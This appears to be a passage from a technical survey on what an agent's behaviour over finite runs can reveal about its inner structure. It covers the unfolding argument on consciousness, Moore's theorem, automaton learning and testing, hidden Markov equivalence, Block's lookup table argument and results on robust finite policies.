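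A system with high Φ can also copy the behaviour of a feed-forward network. In an example from Doerig and colleagues, an engineer inserts a device with very high Φ into a feed-forward network, then adds a second component that exactly reverses the device's effect on the signals. The output doesn't change, but Φ can be as high as the engineer likes. With a suitable device, the network could report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it is experiencing the smell of ham. The idle counter that always answers 0 is a simpler case, since its extra structure doesn't affect its actions either.

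Their real-world example is weaker. They point to feed-forward and recurrent networks that both reached superhuman scores on Atari games, and call such systems identical to a close approximation. But similar scores don't show that the networks have the same input-output function.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* objects that a system and its feed-forward copy are equivalent only when both start from the same initial conditions, and that the copy tends to diverge when someone intervenes on it. Doerig and colleagues treat interventions such as implanted electrodes or magnetic stimulation of the brain as additional inputs. This works for any list of interventions fixed beforehand, because an engineer can design the copy to respond correctly to all of them. But an intervention that isn't on the list could still distinguish the copy from the original. *Time consciousness* objects that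 the argument depends on dividing time into discrete moments at which a system receives an input or gives an output. This objection seems weaker if a sufficiently fine division captures everything an experiment can measure.

#### What counts as evidence?

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, concentrate on the premises about evidence and deny that all data about consciousness must come from public reports. Researchers can infer that an alert person paying attention to a clear image sees it consciously, because they know that they themselves would. This inference relies on the person having a brain like theirs, which a feed-forward robot doesn't have. They add that the human cerebellum, whose processing is largely feed-forward, has no particular role in consciousness.

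They also propose a test of recurrence. A researcher could use magnetic stimulation to disrupt recurrent processing in part of the brain, then ask volunteers whether their experience changed, or undergo the procedure themselves. The result could be good evidence about humans, and interpreting it wouldn't require assuming RPT. But it wouldn't settle whether a feed-forward copy built to give the same reports under the same stimulation has experiences. Usher and colleagues accept that limit and recommend testing theories on humans before applying them to very different systems.

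Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, had already answered critics who appealed to first-person experience. They argue that under integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness has no measurable effects, so people's reports about their own experience aren't trustworthy. IIT takes its axioms from such reports, so they conclude that accepting the theory means rejecting its foundations.

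For an agent's structural features, the argument shows only that behaviour over bounded runs doesn't identify whether the agent has a feedback loop if the admissible class includes networks with and without one. An engineer can still investigate this scientifically by opening the machine and looking for a loop. Inspection can count as evidence because a memory or a feedback loop is a fact about internal organisation. The fourth premise blocks this route for consciousness, since finding a loop doesn't tell us whether the system is conscious unless we already have a theory connecting the two.

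#### Does the argument prove too much?

Usher and colleagues argue that the same reasoning would rule out theories that its proponents want to keep. Functionalists hold that what matters for the mind is the role each internal state plays, whatever the system is made of. But if behaviour doesn't determine a system's wiring, it doesn't determine its algorithm either. For example, adding a number to any algorithm's numerical input and then subtracting it again gives a different algorithm with the same results. So if theories about wiring are unscientific for this reason, theories about algorithms should be too.

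The disagreement is clearest over Global Workspace Theory, which associates consciousness with making information available throughout the brain. Doerig and colleagues exempt it because a feed-forward network can perform the same function. In their toy model, each layer copies the contents of the workspace to the next, and other processes can read them at any layer. Herzog and colleagues say that even a lookup table of the workspace would count as a workspace, if the term is defined by function. Usher and colleagues reply that the table and the workspace share only their outward behaviour, so treating them as the same amounts to behaviourism. That objection seems right if "function" includes how information is processed as well as the outputs.

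*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates the two senses by distinguishing a system's algorithm from its intrinsic causal structure. It counts a recurrent network and its feed-forward copy as equivalent algorithms with different causal structures, because signals in the copy travel only one way and its components don't constrain one another. RPT can then be read as a theory about either the algorithm or the causal structure. The unfolding argument is a problem for the causal reading, but the algorithmic reading is compatible with the copy being conscious.

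*Falsification and consciousness*, by Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel, extends the argument to any substitution that leaves a system's reports unchanged but alters what a theory predicts about its experience. Hoel (2025) applies this approach to language models in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. He argues that a series of substitutions could turn a fixed language model into a network with a single hidden layer and then into a lookup table, with the outputs unchanged or nearly so throughout. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, its predictions change while the evidence stays the same, and Hoel regards it as falsified. If it implies that both are conscious, its predictions follow from the outputs alone, and he regards it as trivial.

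Hoel thinks the substitution argument doesn't apply to humans because they learn continually. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, apart from differences due to randomness or to internal changes that inputs don't cause. A static copy can't replace a system that learns. One could object that the copy could receive the whole history along with the current input. Hoel answers that this changes the input, so it is no longer a proper substitution.

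Hoel's definition doesn't separate learning from ordinary memory. The parity agent also gives different answers to the same observation at different times, although its update rule never changes. The finite tree can likewise reproduce a learning agent's behaviour for T steps by using its current node as a record of the past, so it doesn't need to receive the history from outside and isn't static by his definition. Hoel allows for substitutes that change their internal memory, and he doesn't claim to have ruled out every substitute for a learning system.

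Doerig and colleagues attribute the recurrence of human brains to efficiency. Feed-forward networks generally need many more neurons to compute the same function, although image recognition is an exception, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy. Recurrence might therefore accompany consciousness in humans because it makes processing efficient, without being what consciousness consists of. Size limits can also help an observer who only wants to know how an agent works. If the agent is known to be too small to contain an unrolled copy or a tree of all its histories, its behaviour can rule out those structures.

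## When a limit on memory makes finite runs enough

An agent that imitates another for T steps and then behaves differently needs extra states to track when to switch. An agent with at most n states can delay the switch only for a limited time, so if an observer knows n, the agent's behaviour over long enough runs determines all its later behaviour. Edward Moore proved in 1956 how long the runs must be.

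### How soon two agents must differ

By Moore's theorem, if two states of the same N-state machine are not equivalent, then some sequence of at most N − 1 observations leads to different actions depending on which of the two states the machine starts in.

The proof sorts the machine's states into groups over a series of rounds. Two states share a group at round k if the machine takes the same actions from both on every sequence of up to k observations. At round 0 there is nothing to compare, so all N states form one group. Later rounds can split groups but never merge them. Two states stay together at round k + 1 exactly when they take the same action on each single observation and their next states share a group at round k. If a round splits nothing, the next one applies the same test to the same groups, so the groups never change again. Every round before that adds at least one group. Since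 N states can form at most N groups, the splitting ends within N − 1 rounds, and any states still together are equivalent.

To compare two agents with n₁ and n₂ states, we can treat them as one machine with n₁ + n₂ states and check whether their starting states are equivalent. If the agents ever behave differently, they differ on some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 observations. For two agents with at most n states each, sequences of up to 2n − 1 observations are enough to compare them.

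Two of the agents that answer 0, 0, 1 need every one of those steps. Each passes through states A, B and C, but after C the first returns to A and the second returns to B. With subscripts for the two agents, the groups split like this:

| Steps compared | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | A₁ A₂ B₁ B₂ C₁ C₂ |
| 1 | A₁ A₂ B₁ B₂ / C₁ C₂ |
| 2 | A₁ A₂ / B₁ B₂ / C₁ C₂ |
| 3 | A₁ A₂ / B₁ B₂ / C₁ / C₂ |
| 4 | A₁ A₂ / B₁ / B₂ / C₁ / C₂ |
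| 5 | A₁ / A₂ / B₁ / B₂ / C₁ / C₂ |

The starting states, A₁ and A₂, can be told apart only at the fifth step, which is the limit of 2n − 1 when n is 3. Longer chains of the same design take the full 2n − 1 steps for every larger n, so no shorter run length would work in general.

The theorem also implies that an agent that matches an n-state agent for T steps but differs from it later must have at least T + 2 − n states. For the one-state agent that always answers 0 and runs of ten steps, the minimum is eleven states, which is how many the counter has.

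### What the limit excludes

A limit on memory can rule out most behaviours. With two possible observations and two possible actions, a behaviour over three steps specifies an action after each of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 observation sequences, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 behaviours. A two-state agent has four rules, one for each pair of state and observation, and each rule gives one of two actions and one of two next states. That allows 4^4 = 256 agents. Of these, 64 never leave their starting state, and another 48 reach a second state that is equivalent to the first. These 112 agents act like one-state agents and produce only 4 behaviours. The other 144 each produce a different behaviour, so two-state agents produce 148 in total, less than 1% of the 16,384.

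By the 2n − 1 rule, any two of those 148 behaviours differ within three steps, so three steps were enough to single out the parity agent among two-state agents. Ten steps allow 2^2046 possible behaviours, but two-state agents still produce only 148 of them.

An observer can refute the limit but not confirm it. A two-state agent can produce only 148 of the three-step behaviours, so any of the other 16,236 would show that the agent has more than two states. But a larger agent can also produce any of the 148 for three steps and then do something else.

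### Long runs and many runs

The 2n − 1 rule limits how long an observer's runs need to be, but not how many are needed. Consider an agent with a password of 20 binary observations. It answers 1 at the twentieth step if all twenty observations have matched the password, and it answers 0 in every other case. Twenty of its 21 states record how many observations have matched so far, and the remaining state covers every situation in which the password is no longer possible. Over 20 steps, the agent differs from one that always answers 0 on only one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible observation sequences.

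Runs of 20 steps are long enough to expose this agent, but an observer who picks sequences at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the password in a thousand runs. Even with a million runs, the chance is only about 61%.

Moore used machines of this kind, now known as combination locks, to show that identifying an unknown machine can be hard. In the lecture slides *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis states that a tester may have to try all d^(n−1) combinations for a lock with n states and d possible inputs. No choice of tests avoids this, because each failed attempt rules out only one combination.

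### Learning an agent by asking questions

Many agents are much easier to identify. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine through two kinds of query. In a membership query, the observer chooses a sequence of observations and can find out what the agent does after it by resetting the agent and running it on that sequence. In an equivalence query, the observer proposes a complete machine and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the machine and the agent differ.

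The algorithm records the agent's answers in a table. Each row stands for a history, and each column for a continuation. For the parity agent, the table soon looks like this:

| History | Action if 0 comes next | Action if 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The learner provisionally treats histories with identical rows as the same state. Here there are two distinct rows, and adding an observation to a history always leads to one of them, so the learner correctly proposes a machine with two states.

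The learner adds a state when extending a history by one observation gives a row it has not seen before. If two histories have the same row but the same observation leads them to different rows, it adds a longer continuation as a new column, which separates them. When neither happens, it proposes a machine. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so an agent whose minimal machine has n states takes at most n proposals. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with the number of possible observations, the length of the longest counterexample and n.

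With the password agent, the learner's first table contains only 0s, so the learner proposes the agent that always answers 0. The only useful reply is a counterexample that contains the password. If the counterexample is the password itself, the learner can recover all 21 states from a table of 903 entries. The equivalence query replaces a search that could take up to a million runs, but an observer who has only the agent has no one to answer that query.

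Observers who can't choose what they observe can still model another agent as a finite automaton and check each new action against the model's prediction, as the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes. But many machines may fit the same record, and finding the smallest is hard. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, cite Gold's 1978 proof that the problem is NP-complete for automata that give yes-or-no answers.

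### Testing a proposed machine

Conformance testing replaces the equivalence query with a list of runs. The tester has a proposed minimal machine with n states and assumes that the agent has at most n + k states. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow each showed how to construct a list on which every agent within that bound that behaves differently from the proposed machine fails at least one run.

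Each test has three parts. The first follows a short route from the starting state and then takes one of the proposed machine's transitions. The second is any sequence of up to k further observations, in case the agent has states beyond those already reached. The third is a separating sequence to check which state the agent is in, chosen from a set that includes one for every pair of the proposed machine's states. In *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, Soucha (2019) bases algorithms for testing and learning on better ways to construct separating sequences.

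For the parity agent with no extra states, three runs are enough: 0, 0; 1, 0, 0; and 1, 1, 0. The last observation in each run reveals the current state, because on a 0 the agent answers 0 from Even and 1 from Odd. An observer who tried every three-step sequence would need eight runs.

Allowing one extra state raises the number of runs from three to six. Yannakakis explains that k extra states multiply the amount of testing by d^k, because they could form a combination lock. For the parity agent, twenty extra states would require about three million runs. A tester who is confident that the agent has no extra states can therefore check a large machine in fairly few test steps, because with a reliable reset the total length of the tests grows no faster than dn³.

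A tester who cares about only one property, such as whether an agent ever takes a particular action, can combine the methods. In black box checking, which Yannakakis developed with Doron Peled and Moshe Vardi, a learner builds a model and a program searches it for violations of the property. The tester then tries any violation on the real system. The fault is real if the system reproduces it; otherwise, the learner uses the failed prediction as a counterexample to improve the model. When the model has no violations, conformance tests compare it with the system. The guarantee still depends on the assumed number of extra states.

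### What is lost without a reset

Without a reset, a tester gets only one attempt at the password. After one wrong observation, the password agent enters a state that it never leaves, and from then on it behaves exactly like the agent that always answers 0. Most results about testing without resets therefore assume that the machine can get from any state to any other.

Even then, the observer may be unable to work out where the agent started. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* presents Moore's theorem that some machines have this property although a suitable experiment can distinguish any two of their states. A three-state agent is enough to show why:

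| State | On observation 0 | On observation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | answers 0, moves to C | answers 1, moves to B |
| B | answers 0, moves to C | answers 0, moves to A |
| C | answers 1, moves to A | answers 0, moves to A |

Observation 1 distinguishes A from B, and observation 0 distinguishes B from C. But if the agent starts in B and first receives a 0, it gives the same answer as it would from A, and both states lead to C, so its later behaviour can't reveal which of the two it started in. If it first receives a 1, B and C become indistinguishable in the same way. An observer who could reset the agent to its starting state could try 0 in one run and 1 in the next, and two answers of 0 would identify B.

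The observer can still find out which state the agent is in now. After a 0, the agent is in C if it answered 0 and in A if it answered 1, wherever it started. An input sequence whose answers always reveal the current state is called a homing sequence. Every minimal machine has one, because whenever the agent could be in either of two states, the observer can add inputs that separate them. Each addition takes at most n − 1 steps, and at most n − 1 additions are needed, so some homing sequence has no more than (n − 1)² steps. Ginsburg's *On the Length of the Smallest Uniform Experiment Which Distinguishes the Terminal States of a Machine* was an early attempt to find the shortest length that always works.

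Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire used homing sequences to learn machines that can't be reset. Whenever the homing sequence produces the same answers, the agent is in the same state afterwards, so the learner can use that state as a starting point and run a separate copy of Angluin's algorithm for each set of answers. The learner isn't given a homing sequence, so it starts with a candidate and extends it if the same test later gives different answers from what should be the same state. The method is randomised and runs in polynomial time, but it still needs someone to supply counterexamples.

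For conformance testing, Yannakakis concludes that a tester without a reset can check that the agent has the right transitions and actions but may be unable to verify its initial state. A successful test ends with the agent in a known state, so the unverified initial state matters little for predicting future behaviour, but it matters more for working out what the agent would have done from the beginning.

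### Random agents

A similar bound holds for agents that act at random. The standard results are about hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol from each. If two such models have n₁ and n₂ hidden states and give the same probability to every sequence of n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols, they give the same probability to every sequence of any length. Zubia and Jansen trace this result to Azaria Paz's 1971 work.

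The reason is similar to Moore's, but with dimensions in place of groups. For each hidden state of the first model, we write down the probability that the model has emitted the symbols so far and is now in that state. We do the same for the second model, but with minus signs, which gives a list of n₁ + n₂ numbers. The sum of the list is the difference between the two models' probabilities for those symbols.

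Each new symbol multiplies the list by a fixed matrix. The weighted sums of the lists produced by up to k symbols form a space. This space has dimension 1 at k = 0 and gains at least one dimension each time k increases by 1, until it stops growing for good. It can't have more than n₁ + n₂ dimensions, so it stops growing by k = n₁ + n₂ − 1. Every later list is then a weighted sum of earlier ones, and if the entries of each earlier list sum to zero, so do the entries of each later list.

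The same argument covers an agent that receives observations, with one matrix for each observation-action pair. For example, the agent with one noisy hidden bit has infinitely many causal states but only two hidden states. If the observer knows that the agent has at most two hidden states, its action probabilities over three steps, for every sequence of observations, determine all its later behaviour.

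The observer doesn't need to compare every sequence when both models are known. In *Efficient Tests for Equivalence of Hidden Markov Processes and Quantum Random Walks*, Faigle and Schönhuth (2008) compare only a small set of sequences that determines the rest. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of symbols times the fourth power of the larger number of hidden states. *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (2018) gives another finite test, whose length depends on the particular models.

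All these results require exact probabilities. Suppose one agent always answers 0 and another answers 1 with a probability of one in a million at every step. Each has one state, so by the bound, a single step is enough to distinguish them. But an observer needs about three million steps to have a 95% chance of seeing even one 1. One run per sequence is enough to distinguish deterministic agents, but a small enough difference between random agents can go undetected in any fixed number of runs.

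### Why the hidden states are still not unique

Even someone who knew all the probabilities exactly couldn't identify the hidden states from them because, as Zubia and Jansen note, adding redundant states or renaming existing ones leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Other differences are more substantial. For example, two agents might both answer 0 to the first clock tick, 0 or 1 with equal probability to the second, and 0 from then on. One tosses a coin at the second tick. The other tosses it at the first tick and stores the result until the second. After the first tick, only the agent that stored a result has decided its next answer, but the two behave identically, so no behavioural experiment can show when the decision took place.

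Computer scientists use bisimulation to compare hidden states rather than outputs. It groups states that have the same output probabilities and the same total probability of moving into each group. An algorithm finds these groups by repeated splitting, much as in Moore's proof. Grouping states this way leads to the minimal machine for deterministic agents, but for random agents it can leave several machines that produce the same behaviour, as with the two coin-tossers.

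Zubia and Jansen study how hard it is to decide whether an allowed family contains a different model that gives the same probabilities as a given hidden Markov model. The problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but it is NP-hard even when some of the model's numbers are fixed and the rest can vary independently. That remains true if harmless differences, such as renamed states, don't count. So even when we know an agent's design, it can be hard to tell whether anyone could have inferred that design from the agent's behaviour.

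### Where a limit on memory could come from

An agent's hardware limits its memory, but that limit is usually far too high to be useful. An agent with 64 bits of memory can be in 2^64 states, so the 2n − 1 rule requires runs of about 2^65 steps, which would take more than a thousand years at a billion steps per second. If an agent answers 0 for a million steps, any agent that would do the same and later answer 1 must have more than a million states, which takes only 20 bits of memory.

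Knowing the agent's design can give a tighter limit. For example, a controller built with twelve modes and no other memory has at most twelve states. But knowing the design requires looking inside the agent, or trusting someone who has, and the limit fails if the agent can store information in its surroundings.

Biologists can't ask a designer how much memory an organism has. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, argue that living things have limited computing resources and so must compress their history into a limited number of internal states. They fit probabilistic finite-state agents of increasing size to recorded behaviour and look for the size beyond which adding states barely improves prediction.

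In one of their data sets, rats hear clicks on both sides and get water if they choose the side with more clicks. Models with two or three states can't accumulate evidence. A model with four states reproduces the rats' choices closely, and a fifth state, occupied mainly when the two counts are nearly equal, improves the fit. In another data set, mice choose between two ports that deliver water with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the better port changes from time to time. For the mice, the improvement in fit levels off at about four states.

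These results show that a small model is enough to predict the recorded behaviour, but the animals may have more than four or five internal states. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of states, so a limited data set isn't enough to fit a large model, even if a large model would describe the animal better. A task that requires little memory also can't reveal much about the animal's internal states.

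A model that reproduces an agent's behaviour can have far fewer states than the agent, as a test by Nicoletti and Celani shows. Their artificial agent adds up the digits it receives and chooses between two actions according to whether the total is odd or even. From 50 runs of 100 steps, the method recovered the behaviour exactly with three states, one for the random first action and one for each parity, although the agent itself stored a total that grew throughout the run. For another artificial agent, several fitted models with different internal dynamics had exactly the same behaviour, and Nicoletti and Celani regard them as equally valid descriptions of its strategy. That is reasonable if "strategy" means the rule connecting histories to actions, but not if it means the agent's internal mechanism.

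Moore's bound requires only a limit on the number of states in the minimal machine. If the observer knew in advance that three states were enough to produce the artificial agent's behaviour, the growth in its total number of states wouldn't matter. A good fit to finite data can't show that three states are enough, because another model with a longer memory would fit the same data equally well.

A preference for simple agents doesn't supply it either, if simplicity means a short description. "Answer 0 for the first 2^64 ticks, then answer 1" is a very short rule, but the smallest machine that follows it has more than 2^64 states. If an agent's program length is limited but its working memory is not, some run length would still separate every pair of agents that behave differently, because there are only finitely many programs within the limit. But no algorithm could calculate a sufficient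 run length for every limit, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. A program can answer 0 while some other computation runs and 1 once it stops, so an observer who knew how long to watch could find out whether that computation ever stops.

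## The lookup table as a rival explanation

A lookup table policy lists an action for each of finitely many histories and gives one default action for all others. Its mechanism is trivial but its description can be enormous, whereas a short program can have more states than anyone could test. A long enough table can match any deterministic agent for T steps, so it is a rival to every explanation that involves a world model or a planner.

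### Block's argument

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used such a table to argue that behaviour can't establish intelligence. His starting point was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden respondent for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. Judges can be gullible, so Block replaced their verdict with a stricter standard: the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then argued that even this capacity isn't enough:

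1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour.
2. A large team with enough time could therefore write a sensible reply to every series of remarks that fits into an hour.
3. A machine that only looks up these replies has the capacity to answer sensibly whatever the judge types.
4. That machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity to answer sensibly doesn't guarantee intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

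The second premise uses the same tree of histories that can imitate any agent over a bounded run. Block imagines that the programmers fill it with the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. He thinks the finished machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

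The first premise depends on the time limit. Without it, a series of remarks could have any length, and no finite list could cover them all. The argument also requires each remark to come from a finite set, which typing guarantees. To extend the argument to a robot, Block supposes that the robot's senses register only finitely many different stimuli in a finite time, as a camera does if its pictures consist of a fixed number of black or white dots.

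The table can pass a test of any length if its programmers know the length in advance. Block considers the objection that a judge could pick the length at random, and replies that people have an upper limit too, since few could pass a test lasting ninety years. A better objection is that a person who had unlimited memory and never got bored or died could go on for ever, whereas the table would still run out. Block accepts this contrast but points out that it concerns the mechanisms behind the conversation, which can't be part of a purely behavioural standard.

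Block also describes a machine that never runs out of replies. If human memory can hold only two hundred years of conversation, programmers could perhaps write conversations that return to their beginning after a thousand years. Such a machine would be finite but would no longer be a lookup table policy, because its loops would let it give varied replies to infinitely many histories.

The fourth premise is controversial because people disagree about what intelligence is. It is easier to see that the machine doesn't plan, since it matches the conversation so far against its list and prints the stored reply without predicting where that reply will lead. So if the admissible agents include tables of any size, behaviour over bounded runs can't show that an agent plans, however we define intelligence.

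### How large the table is

With k possible observations, a complete table for T steps needs k + k² + … + k^T entries, one for each sequence of one to T observations. For binary observations, the sum is 2^(T+1) − 2.

| Possible observations | Steps | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,046 |
| 2 | 50 | 2^51 − 2, about 2.25 × 10^15 |
| 2 | 100 | about 2.5 × 10^30 |
| 10^15 | 50 | about 10^750 |

If the agent has two actions, each entry takes one bit. The table for 50 binary steps would then fill about 280 terabytes, which an ordinary data centre could store. A computer writing a billion entries per second would finish it in 26 days. Another 50 steps would multiply the table's size by about a million billion.

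The last row of the table represents conversation. Block discusses an objection based on George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half of the hundred sentences, the tree needs about 10^750 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

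### Impossible or only improbable?

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that physics might allow the machine if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible. A builder could also make the machine smaller by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by combining a small tree with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program, two hundred lines long, picked out keywords and turned them into questions.

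Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible and asks for slightly less than a logical proof. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a verifier asks unpredictable questions until anyone making a false claim would almost certainly have failed. Shieber argues that a Turing test can work this way, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. If the judge is equally likely to choose any of the 10^750 series of remarks, a table with one entry for every particle in the universe has at most a one in 10^670 chance of covering the chosen series.

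Hector Levesque made a similar point with arithmetic in 2009. A table of the sums of twenty numbers, each with up to ten digits, needs 10^200 entries. Someone who gives correct answers from a book of ordinary size can't be looking up the sums, so the book must contain some method of addition.

If the universe can store only a limited amount of information, a complete table for an hour's conversation is physically impossible. An incomplete table could still pass a particular test if the judge asked only what it covered, but this is improbable. How improbable depends on the judge. The figure of one in 10^670 assumes that every series of remarks is equally likely, but most judges are more predictable than that. It also assumes that the default reply fails, although Weizenbaum's program shows that a stock reply can be good enough for a while. For 50 binary steps, a complete table fits in a data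 centre, so we can't conclude that such a table is impossible or that a table is unlikely to pass.

Ruling out the lookup table doesn't show how the agent works. Block imagines a computer that reproduces a person's behaviour by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. This computer wouldn't need to grow with the length of the conversation, because it would solve the same equations repeatedly, but Block doubts that it would be intelligent. Shieber therefore claims only that Block's argument fails to discredit the Turing test, and leaves open whether some other argument succeeds.

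McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges the fourth premise instead. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, a compiler could convert it into a table by working out its replies in advance, without programmers having to think them up. McDermott concludes that the table would be an optimised version of the program, "with the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". If so, Block can't assume that the machine is unintelligent merely because looking something up is trivial.

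A planner may have produced the lookup table's entries, but the finished table doesn't plan during the run. Scott Garrabrant allowed for this in his 2019 question about agent-like architecture by counting an optimiser in the table's causal history as such architecture. That seems a reasonable account of where the behaviour came from, but it gives no reason to expect the table to plan once its entries run out.

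McDermott also points out that a convincing table would have to store delays, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The judges also mustn't compare notes, since two who typed the same remarks would get the same replies. Comparing notes amounts to resetting the agent and repeating the inputs. It would expose a table imitating a person, but it couldn't distinguish a table from a deterministic planner, because both give the same replies to the same inputs.

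### Altair's proposal

The replies based on size suggest that a long run, good performance and a short description might together rule out everything except agents. Altair's proposal in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* relies on these three conditions, where T is the run length and L is the maximum description length.

Without the performance filter, almost every policy would remain, and Altair expects most policies to have practically no agent structure, just as most settings of a neural network's parameters give a network that does nothing useful. The length limit is there because any policy that performs well has a lookup-table version that performs equally well. A shorter policy with the same behaviour must exploit some pattern in the table, and Altair hopes this pattern is the structure he is looking for.

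Run length matters because a few lucky actions or a simple rule of thumb can do well in a short run, and a complete table for a short run is small. With binary observations, two actions and a limit of a million bits, a table with one bit per entry fits for runs of up to 18 steps. At 19 steps it needs 1,048,574 bits, which exceeds the limit.

Two of the filters can remove too many policies. If L is very small, no policy performs well, since "there's only so much you can do in a ten-line python program". Altair therefore keeps L above the length of at least one real agent. For a given T, there are finitely many possible action sequences, so performance has a maximum, and a threshold above it eliminates every policy. He therefore measures ε, each policy's shortfall from ideal performance.

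Suppose we score agent structure from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair wants a theorem that gives a function f such that every policy meeting the three conditions scores at least f(T, ε, L). A function that is always 0 would satisfy this trivially, so Altair also wants f to approach 1 as T grows, ε shrinks to zero and L falls towards the length of an agent.

He warns that this limit might not exist, because a function of several variables can approach different values along different paths, as the tables show. If we fix L and let T grow, every complete table eventually becomes too long, and f may rise. If we fix T and let L grow, a perfect table eventually fits, so f must be 0. Altair's L falls, but it can't fall below the length of an agent. If the shortest agent takes a million bits, a perfect table remains at T = 10 however strict the other two filters are. And if harder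 environments call for longer agents, L has to rise with T. If it rose as fast as 2^(T+1), tables would remain at every run length.

This isn't yet a conjecture, because Altair has specified only what kind of object each term refers to, such as a number or a function, and the answer could depend on how the terms are defined. Description length depends on the language, and a language with a one-word name for some enormous table would give that table a short description. The structure score is even harder to define. Altair presumes that a policy with the maximum score will perform ideally, but a definition built to guarantee this might make the theorem true by stipulation.

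The length filter also removes only long policies. The left-hand rule for mazes is short and involves no planning, so the environments must be varied enough to make such rules fail. Altair acknowledges that a set of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure. He also suggests another way to exclude tables: keep enlarging the class of environments until any given table has no entry for the situations that arise.

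### What robust performance implies

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a formal version of that last suggestion. It considers a sequence of growing environments, each containing all the states and transitions of the one before. Every environment is a finite controlled Markov process, meaning that the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and no reward is defined. Each environment has a finite set of goals, which includes all the goals of the smaller environments.

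A goal and a starting state together form an initial condition. The performance of a policy π in the n-th environment is the sum of its chances of success over all initial conditions there:

Perf_n(π) = Σ Pr(success | π, goal, starting state)

This sum never falls as n grows, because old initial conditions stay in it. At worst it levels off, and at best it grows as fast as the number of initial conditions. The post calls one policy more robust than another when its performance grows faster.

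Suppose the n-th environment consists of n separate rooms, each with a left end and a right end. The agent can start at either end of any room. The actions "left" and "right" take it to the corresponding end, and its only goal is to be at each end of its room at least twice. A policy that always heads for the opposite end succeeds from all 2n starting points, while one that always chooses the same action never succeeds. A table with the right entries for the first thousand rooms succeeds from all 2,000 starting points in the thousandth environment, but from only 2,000 of the 2,000,000 in the millionth.

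The general bound on tables has a short proof. The input to a policy includes the goal and the whole history, and so also the starting state. A finite table therefore mentions only finitely many initial conditions, say C of them. From any other initial condition, the agent never meets an input in its table, so it takes the default action d throughout the run and does exactly as well as the constant policy that always chooses d. The C initial conditions in the table can add at most 1 each, which gives

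Perf_n(table) ≤ C + Perf_n(always d).

C doesn't depend on n, so in the long run a table's performance can't grow faster than that of the constant policy for its default action. Any policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy is therefore not a lookup table policy. The inequality supports a slightly stronger result than the post states. A policy can't be a lookup table policy if its lead over each constant policy grows without limit, even if their performances grow at the same rate, as they would if a constant policy reached a fixed share of the goals.

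#### From robustness to loops

The second half of the proof assumes that a finite automaton implements the policy. At each decision, the automaton reads the goal and history as a string, and the state it finishes in determines the action. If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, the inputs leading to the other actions would form a finite list, because there are finitely many actions. The policy would then be a table with that one action as its default. A policy that isn't a table must therefore have at least two actions with infinitely many inputs each.

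An automaton with N states that reads N or more characters must pass through some state twice. If infinitely many inputs lead to each of the two actions, some inputs for each action must have at least N characters, because the alphabet is finite. Those inputs take the automaton around a loop, and repeating the loop any number of times still leads to the same action. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* concludes that a robust policy's automaton contains at least two "classifying" cycles, which lead to different actions. A lookup table's automaton needs only one, at the end of its tree, where every input too long for the table leads to the default action.

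The two cycles may consist of the same states, although the post describes them as distinct. For example, an automaton that alternates between two states with every character has a single loop, but it gives one action if it ends in the first state and another if it ends in the second. The proof establishes only that at least two actions depend on looping.

#### Why one environment isn't enough

High performance in a single finite environment can't support the same conclusion. A finite table can come as close as we like to the best possible performance there by listing the best action for enough inputs. The same is true of any finite series of environments, so an observer who has tested a thousand of them can't rule out a table that fails in the next one. No finite test can confirm the unlimited growth that the theorem assumes.

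Finite evidence can rule out a lookup table if the table's size is limited. A table with at most C rows lists at most C initial conditions, so a policy that beats every constant policy by more than C in a single environment can't be such a table. In the rooms example, a perfect score in the thousandth environment rules out every table with fewer than 2,000 rows.

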